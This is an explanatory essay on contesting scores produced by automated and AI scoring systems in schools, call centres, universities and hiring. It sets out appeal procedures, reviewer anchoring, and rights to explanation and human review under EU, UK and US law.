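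The procedure also suits institutions better than families. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* explains that the district's testing coordinator files the request and has to supply a purchase order number. A fee discourages weak requests, and reviewers' time costs money. The state says that scoring every essay by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. But if the state charged for every request that changed nothing in 2026, districts owed about $2.6 million, so part of the cost of finding errors moved to the people who suspected them.

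Since December 2025, Texas has rescored essays without a request when a student's total is within one point of the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency (2026). State law does not require this until the 2027–28 school year. The change helps students whose schools would never have asked for a review. It would miss an essay given 0 instead of 6, as in Lowell, unless the student's total fell just below a boundary.

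### Notice, the record and the criteria

To challenge a score sensibly, people need to know that a model gave it. They also need the criteria the model applied and the record, meaning the work itself and its score on each criterion. When a firm scores an adviser's calls with software, as the Co-op does, the record would include the recording as well as the transcript, because the error may be in the transcription.

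Texas offered very little of this at first. After the first computer-scored round, district staff could view only the written answers that had scored zero, by appointment, and officials would not explain the rubric or discuss the scoring, according to the Texas Education Agency. Starting in spring 2026, districts could download students' written answers, as the Texas Education Agency (2025) had announced. Requests tripled that spring. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the rise to superintendents telling each other about the process, but being able to read the answers probably helped too.

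Pannini and Benassi found that many workers in British call centres couldn't see the scoring criteria. They surveyed more than 700 workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives across eight telecoms and finance centres. Some workers' scores had dropped without explanation after their employers introduced the sentiment software. Managers and suppliers typically said that it analysed only the technical content of calls, but many representatives suspected that it also responded to accents and could disadvantage neurodiverse staff. Without the criteria, workers couldn't test that suspicion or find out what to do differently. The representatives said the resulting metrics could affect variable pay by up to 40%.

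A model's explanation of a score is a poor substitute for a record of how the score was produced. *Beyond human subjectivity and error* (2024), a proposal for machine-assisted grading, includes a tool that writes feedback after a person has entered a mark, such as 5 out of 10. The paper presents the tool as a way to save graders time, which it may well do, but the model writes the explanation to fit a mark that somebody has already chosen. If a worker asks why a call scored 58% and the employer then puts the question to a model, the answer may likewise be plausible but have little to do with how the score arose.

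### A reviewer who has not seen the machine's mark

A reviewer who knows the machine's mark may drift towards it. One way to describe the drift is

reviewed mark = own mark + k × (machine mark − own mark)

where k is 0 for a reviewer who ignores the machine and 1 for a reviewer who copies it. Suppose a reviewer would give an essay 70 without any outside influence, the machine gave it 58 and the pass mark is 65. If k is 0.5, the reviewed mark is 64 and the student fails again. Any k above 5/12, or about 0.42, has the same result.

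*Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) used a procedure that can measure this drift. Ten trainee teachers and five experienced ones marked 50 essays alone. They then saw a scoring program's marks, confidence and explanations, and could revise their own marks. The difference between a marker's two marks measures how far the program moved them, but not whether the move was a mistake, since a beginner who moves towards a good program's mark becomes more accurate. These markers had also chosen a mark before they saw the program's, whereas a manager who opens a call because the software scored it badly already knows the score.

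People don't always stick to an earlier score. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023), a randomised trial, compared the revised scores of reviewers who had first given a research paper lower scores with the scores of a control group. A randomly chosen control score was higher than a randomly chosen revised score about 50% of the time, as expected without anchoring. If the reviewers had stayed close to their first scores, the control group's scores would have tended to be higher. The trial tested whether reviewers stick to their own scores, so it is only indirect evidence about whether people stick to a machine's.

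Hiding the machine's mark from reviewers is easy, so an organisation doesn't need to know how much the mark influences them before doing it. If it wants to know, it can give reviewers old scripts and show the machine's mark on a random half. Mixing appealed scripts with ordinary ones also helps, because a reviewer who knows a script is under appeal also knows that someone thinks its score is too low.

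*Beyond human subjectivity and error* also proposes that a person mark first, before the machine does. Software then picks out individual questions where the two marks are far apart, and these go to another person, such as a more senior academic. Because the machine marks second, its mark can't influence the first marker.

### A standard the model did not write

Even a blind reviewer will repeat the model's error if they rely on the model's standard. For example, a reviewer who follows a model-written answer key that uses forces to explain why a ball falls may again reject a correct answer that uses energy.

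The Massachusetts rule for grade 10 appeals avoids this. Under Massachusetts DESE's *Standards for Competency Determination and Local Graduation Requirements*, a school superintendent who disputes an essay's score has to cite evidence from the essay, the state's scoring guide and the state's published sample essays for each score. If the state's education commissioner accepts the request, two professional scorers rescore the essay, and the commissioner replies within 30 days. The rule lists no fee. But it covers only grade 10 English and maths, so the elementary school in Lowell had to rely on a separate process for reporting discrepancies.

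A different score from a human reviewer doesn't prove that the machine was wrong. Several Texas districts challenged computer scoring in court and lost in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that a rescore shows whether the system and a human grader agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". Texas reviews also can't lower a score, which makes the results harder to interpret. If two careful markers agree on 60% of essays, and the second is equally likely to score higher or lower on the rest, rescoring essays at random would raise 20% of the scores even if the original marks had no bias. The success rate in 2026 was close to that, at 21%, even though schools had chosen answers they thought deserved more.

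The engine doesn't look worse than people in these figures either. People had given the original mark in 42% of the cases where a score rose, although they mark only about a quarter of the answers, so a human-marked answer was roughly twice as likely as a computer-marked one to have its score raised. This may be because the answers that go to people are harder to mark, or because schools submitted more of them.

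### The power to change the result

Some of the call centres that Pannini and Benassi studied let employees ask a manager to review a call with a negative score, while in others such a review was hard to get. Workers felt less negative about the software where they could challenge a score more easily and a manager could correct it. But these workplaces may have differed in other ways, and a centre that lets managers overrule software may also be one where people already trust the managers. Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026), in *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, interviewed 34 call-centre workers in Britain and Greece in 2022 and 2023, who traced their grievances less to the technology than to managers, company culture and business models. Less resentment also doesn't show that the corrected scores were right, and Pannini and Benassi found that many managers had only a limited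 understanding of how the algorithms worked.

A correction also has to arrive before people act on the score. In Texas, rescored results come weeks after school ends, so some students spend that time believing they have failed. Massachusetts DESE gave schools six days in 2025, from 6 to 11 August, to report discrepancies and warned that it would not review later reports. Correcting a call-centre worker's score from last month is of limited use unless the employer also pays the missing bonus.

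Whether a review can lower a score affects who asks for one. Massachusetts allows a grade 10 score to fall on appeal and Texas doesn't. The Texas rule leaves every wrongly high score in place, but allowing scores to fall would correct few of them, because people who suspect their score is too high would rarely risk an appeal. The rule also lets students who are unsure about their score appeal without risking a lower one.

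### From one appeal to everyone affected

Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring in 2025, and 85% received higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases the score rose by at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. Across the state, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that schools submitted, compared with 28% for all grades. Chance differences between markers can't easily explain these rates, and careful selection by teachers should have raised the rate in other grades too. A fault in the original scoring of third-grade answers seems more likely, and it would also have affected pupils in districts that didn't request rescoring. The state agency told a superintendent in another district that discrepancies came from the scoring scale and the variability of judging writing, not from automated scoring itself.

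An organisation can look for such patterns by recording the question, the criterion and the version of the scorer for each successful appeal. Suppose one faulty checklist item caused 80 of the 100 wrongly low scores in the invented example. If one in five of the 80 people affected appeals, reviewers correct about 14 scores. If the organisation notices the pattern and has reviewers check that item for everyone who lost marks on it, they correct 72.

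Texas did something similar for short typed answers, which the automated engine doesn't score. The Texas Tribune reported in September 2026 that experts had reviewed more than 1.6 million exams for answers that didn't fit the original rules, and that about 27,200 students gained credit. The agency gave the example of accepting "ferst" for "first". Students did not have to appeal individually, and about twice as many benefited as from all 64,489 rescoring requests.

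Successful appeals are a poor source of training data for the scorer. Nearly all of them concern scores that were too low, so refitting the scorer to those corrections alone would raise everyone's scores, including those that were already too high. Appeals can show where to look for a fault, but any adjustment should be based on the blind, random sample that the organisation uses to check the scorer.

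## Legal rights to an explanation and a human review

Massachusetts and Texas offer appeals because the states chose to. A call-centre worker or job applicant whose employer offers no appeal needs a law that requires one. European, British and American law each provide some of the necessary rights, but most of these apply only when a score leads to a decision about the person.

### Automated decisions in the European Union

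The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. Rejecting a job application would normally have a serious enough effect, but sending someone for coaching probably wouldn't.

An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person has the right to human intervention, to give their own view and to contest the decision. In the third, the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards. The duty falls on the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, usually the school or employer.

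The word "solely" seems to exempt any score that a manager looks at before acting. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that exemption in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her credit score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had nobody to ask, because the lender didn't know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would not have counted as having made a decision.

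A company that sells interview scores to employers looks much like SCHUFA, but whether an employer draws strongly on a score is a question of fact. The German court that referred the SCHUFA case had found that lenders refused almost everyone with a poor score. A rejected applicant would need similar evidence about the employer, and only the employer knows how many low scorers it hires.

The second ruling, from February 2025, concerned Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people in her position to meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The Court ruled that this includes an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula isn't enough, but it might be enough to tell her how much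 the result would have changed with different data. If a company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

This is harder for a model judge than for a credit formula. A language model has no list of weights that its user can read, and the reasons it gives for a mark may not be the ones that produced it. To find out what would have changed the result, a school would have to alter the essay and score it again, in effect running a style-swap test for one person. A truthful explanation to the plain writer who got 62 in the illustrative equation would be that the same content in a chatbot's prose would have got 68. The ruling was about credit, so it is unclear whether a court would require a school to do this.

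Exam candidates have a separate right to access their exam records. In 2017, in a case brought by Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, the Court held that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data. Candidates can therefore ask for copies and have errors in the record corrected, for example if an exam board mixed up two scripts, but they can't use this right to correct wrong answers.

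### The AI Act's postponed duties

The AI Act covers some scoring systems even before anyone uses their scores to make a decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating what students have learned, filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, and monitoring and evaluating workers' performance. Because the list is based on what a system is for, it can cover a model that only suggests marks to a teacher.

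Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, and override them. Schools and employers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before introducing such a system. Under Article 86, anyone seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system also has the right to ask the school or employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

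Nearly all of this has yet to take effect. The National Law Review, a legal news site, reports that an amending regulation moved the start date of the duties for high-risk systems in education and employment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the law firm Cooley, the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists the laws the regulation amends. The GDPR isn't among them, so the delay doesn't affect its Article 22.

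The start date of Article 86 is less clear, because the article is in a different chapter of the Act from the duties on high-risk systems. A lawyer could argue that it already applies. But it covers only decisions that rely on high-risk systems, so people probably can't count on it until the rules for those systems take effect.

Even then, the Act will exempt a listed system that does only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the outcome. One of its examples is software that checks a teacher's past marks for departures from the teacher's usual pattern. The exemption doesn't apply to profiling, which includes using personal data to evaluate someone's performance at work, so the Act should still cover software that scores calls. It is less certain that the Act covers essay marking. The Act as first passed also left out most systems already on the market at the start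 date unless their design later changed significantly, though a supplier that keeps replacing the underlying model might lose that protection.

### Britain's new version of Article 22

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Article 22 had banned significant, solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. The new articles allow them on almost any lawful ground, with stricter limits where the decision uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

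In exchange, the organisation must tell people about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and have a human intervene if they ask. These safeguards apply if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. British courts may take the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings into account but don't have to follow them.

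The Co-op's call scores probably don't qualify for the safeguards. The firm says that its tool makes no decisions, and coaching is unlikely to count as a significant effect. The safeguards would be more likely to apply if an employer's software set bonuses directly from call scores. Pannini and Benassi want Britain to require meaningful human oversight by law. They note that the country has no legislation specific to AI, and that employers often consulted workers' representatives only after deciding to adopt the software.

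British law also gives candidates weaker rights to their exam scripts than EU law does. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets exam bodies refuse candidates a copy of their own answers, although candidates can still get the examiner's comments. The Act's definition of an exam includes some workplace assessments.

### Academic judgement

University students in England and Wales can take a complaint to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), but the Higher Education Act 2004 bars it from considering matters of academic judgement. The OIA defines these as matters where an academic expert's opinion is essential. A student can complain that a university broke its own marking rules, but not that an essay deserved 65 instead of 58. HEPI's *Dear DfE… Show Your Workings* (2025) objects that students who question a result may often be told that it is a matter of academic judgement.

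Jim Dickinson's article *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), on the higher education news site Wonkhe, argues that AI marking could weaken this protection. The protection exists because an expert has looked at the work and formed a view. A student can't dispute that view but can dispute whether anyone formed one. The OIA can examine who or what decided a mark, because that is a question of fact. Its draft rules make this clearer by describing academic judgement as a decision that only someone with the appropriate expertise can make.

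The OIA has already considered a case in which an MBA student argued that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation, and the university denied it. In a July 2025 case summary, the OIA accepted that the marker's account of how they had marked the work deserved more weight than an AI detector's output. Dickinson argues that the marker's account will change once the university has officially made a model part of the marking process.

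Universities usually answer that the judgement is still the academic's, because the model suggests a mark and an academic checks it and signs it off. This could well satisfy the OIA if the academic reads the essay properly. But a careful reading takes about as long as marking, and Dickinson cites Ofqual's observation that there is no efficiency gain if a person properly reviews every response.

He also describes a randomised experiment, published in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2026, that tested how well people check a mark. In it, 1,339 teachers in Greece each received a student's work that the researchers had deliberately mismarked as 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought an AI had given it, and ended up 22% further from the right mark. When it was too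 generous, the supposed source made no difference. This is worrying for appeals, because most people who ask for a review have marks that are too low.

Legal protection for a mark depends on an expert having formed a view, not on the mark being accurate. Supporters of AI marking therefore can't settle the legal question by arguing that it is more consistent than human marking, though some of the evidence from school exams supports that claim. Their stronger argument is that human marking isn't always careful either. An earlier Wonkhe article described workloads that allow 15 minutes to read, mark and comment on a 2,000-word essay, and a hypothetical judge who refuses to protect a mark produced with so little care. If hurried human marks keep their protection, a mark that an academic has checked against a model's may keep it too.

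Some universities have ruled out marking by language models. The University of Leicester, according to Times Higher Education's *Resisting the temptations of AI may be impossible for underpaid markers*, argues that its implicit contract with students promises marking by trained human experts. If a university does use a model and its academics only glance at the marks, it may lose the protection for academic judgement. A result as important as a degree class may also count as a solely automated decision under the new data protection rules. Because the OIA doesn't set marks, a student who won a complaint about this would probably get a fresh mark from an academic, which could be the same as before.

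### Candidate scores as consumer reports

In the United States, a lawsuit is testing whether a 1970 law already gives job applicants the right to see and dispute their scores. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, two job applicants in California, sued the hiring software company Eightfold in January 2026. Nobody disputes that Eightfold scores candidates' fit for a job from 0 to 5 (Fortune, 2026). According to the complaint in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc*, a language model produces the scores from applications, employers' data and online sources, and employers often discard lower-ranked applicants before any person looks at them. The software also allegedly gives applicants labels such as "team player" and "introvert" (Akin, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026).

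The plaintiffs rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which covers much more than credit. A consumer report is any communication from a consumer reporting agency about matters such as someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics, if its users expect to rely on it for purposes such as employment. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply such reports to others. The plaintiffs have to prove only that Eightfold supplied consumer reports without following the Act's procedures, not that the scores are biased or inaccurate.

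If they win, the law firm ZwillGen expects that vendors would need reasonable procedures to make the reports as accurate as possible and a process for investigating disputes. Employers might have to get an applicant's permission before obtaining a score, and warn the applicant before rejecting them because of it.

The case depends largely on where the information comes from. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold collects social media profiles, location data and records of internet activity. Eightfold denies this. It argues that it is a software company and that it neither compiles files on applicants from outside sources nor sells reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). ZwillGen notes that if most of the data come from applicants, a court could conclude that applicants control what the software receives. In 2024 the Consumer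 Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, published guidance that the Act covers algorithmic scores of workers, but the Trump administration withdrew the guidance in 2025.

Epstein Becker Green (2026), an employment law firm, reports that a federal judge heard Eightfold's request to dismiss the case on 4 August 2026 and had not ruled by about the start of September. Even if the plaintiffs win, the Act would probably not cover an employer that runs its own model judge on its own applicants' answers, because that employer isn't supplying a report to anyone else. The Act also excuses agencies from disclosing "risk scores or predictors" when people ask to see their files. Before rejecting an applicant, an employer has to give them a copy of the report, which might include the score. But disputes mainly correct facts, so an applicant could have a wrong job title removed, though they would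 find it much harder to dispute a 2 out of 5 based on correct facts.

Other American cases, like the complaint against HireVue, rely on discrimination law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court has allowed plaintiffs to proceed against Workday itself on claims that its screening software discriminates by age, race and disability. A May 2026 ruling in the case could help people obtain evidence. Workday may keep bias tests it prepared at its lawyers' direction confidential, but the plaintiffs can get the underlying data on how the tools performed.

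Students have a narrower right under FERPA, the federal student-records law. Parents and adult students can see school records and ask the school to correct errors, but they can't use the law to argue that a correctly recorded grade is too low.

### State rules on automated employment decisions

Epstein Becker Green lists the main American rules, most of which require employers to tell people that they use AI.

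| Rule | What it requires of employers | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Notice and a bias audit | In force |
| California, civil rights regulations | Ban on discrimination through automated systems, with bias testing as possible evidence | October 2025 |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | Notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline and firing | January 2026 |
| Texas, TRAIGA | No use of AI with intent to discriminate | January 2026 |
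| California, privacy regulations | Disclosure, and a right to opt out with exceptions, when software replaces human decisions | January 2027 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Notice and disclosure for important decisions | January 2027 |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Notice of the tool's name, its purpose and the data it uses | October 2027 |

As the firm describes them, none of the four rules already in force gives workers a right to have a person reassess a score. Illinois withdrew its draft rules in June 2026, so it has not settled what its notice must contain. Colorado's law replaced a stricter one that would have required risk assessments but never took effect. A discussion draft of a federal AI law would still let states regulate AI in employment.

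California has gone furthest towards human review. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, at the end of September 2026, after vetoing a broader version a year earlier. Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026) reports that employers can't rely solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers. If they rely "primarily" on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision with other information, such as managers' evaluations, peer reviews and personnel files. The worker must get written notice, a description of the data the system used, and contact details for a person who can explain the decision. California laws normally take effect on the following 1 January.

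Requiring other information is better than having a manager approve the software's output, but it works only if that information is independent. If a manager writes an evaluation after reading a year of call scores, the evaluation will agree with the scores without corroborating them. The rule covers only firing and discipline, so a worker who loses a bonus or a promotion because of a score would have to seek protection elsewhere.

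### Scores that only support a decision

Most of these rights depend on a decision, so an employer can avoid some of them by describing a score as support for a manager, but courts don't have to accept that description. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to dismiss drivers was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied.

Outsiders cannot easily show that a manager's involvement was symbolic. A manager who follows the software in 98% of cases may be approving its scores without thinking, or may have checked them and found them right. An employer could tell the difference by inserting some wrong scores and counting how many the managers correct, as the researchers in Greece did. None of the laws described here specifically requires that test.

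Scores can also harm a worker without any single decision that she could contest. Suppose an adviser's average call score is 6 points too low because of her accent. As a result, she gets extra coaching for two years and fewer of the complex cases that lead to promotion. Then the firm makes redundancies and a manager chooses her, citing her lack of experience with complex cases. That reason is true and doesn't mention the software. The AI Act's duties on employers could help her earlier, because they apply to systems that monitor performance whether or not a decision follows. However, they apply only from December 2027 and only in the EU.

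### The standard for the human reviewer

None of these laws specifies how the reviewer should decide the right score. EU data protection regulators say in their guidance that someone who reviews an automated decision needs the authority to change it and should consider all the relevant data. They don't specify whether the reviewer should mark the work afresh or only look for a mistake.

When schools in England ask an exam board to review a GCSE or A-level mark, the reviewer changes it only if there was a marking error, meaning that the original marker could not reasonably have given that mark. This rule is sensible for human markers, because two careful people can differ by a mark or two without either being wrong. But a model judge's errors can be small and all in the same direction, so reviews under the same rule could leave them uncorrected.

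Suppose a model takes 4 marks off every plainly written essay, and a student writes ten such essays that each deserve 72. The model gives each one 68. A reviewer who accepts any mark from 67 to 77 as reasonable would leave all ten unchanged, and the student would average 68, below the 70 needed for a First. A reviewer who marked each essay afresh, without seeing the 68, would give them 72 on average. Neither review would correct the error if the reviewer used an answer key written by the same model. The Massachusetts rule for grade 10 appeals is more specific on this point than the general laws, because it names the scoring guide and sample essays that an appeal must cite.
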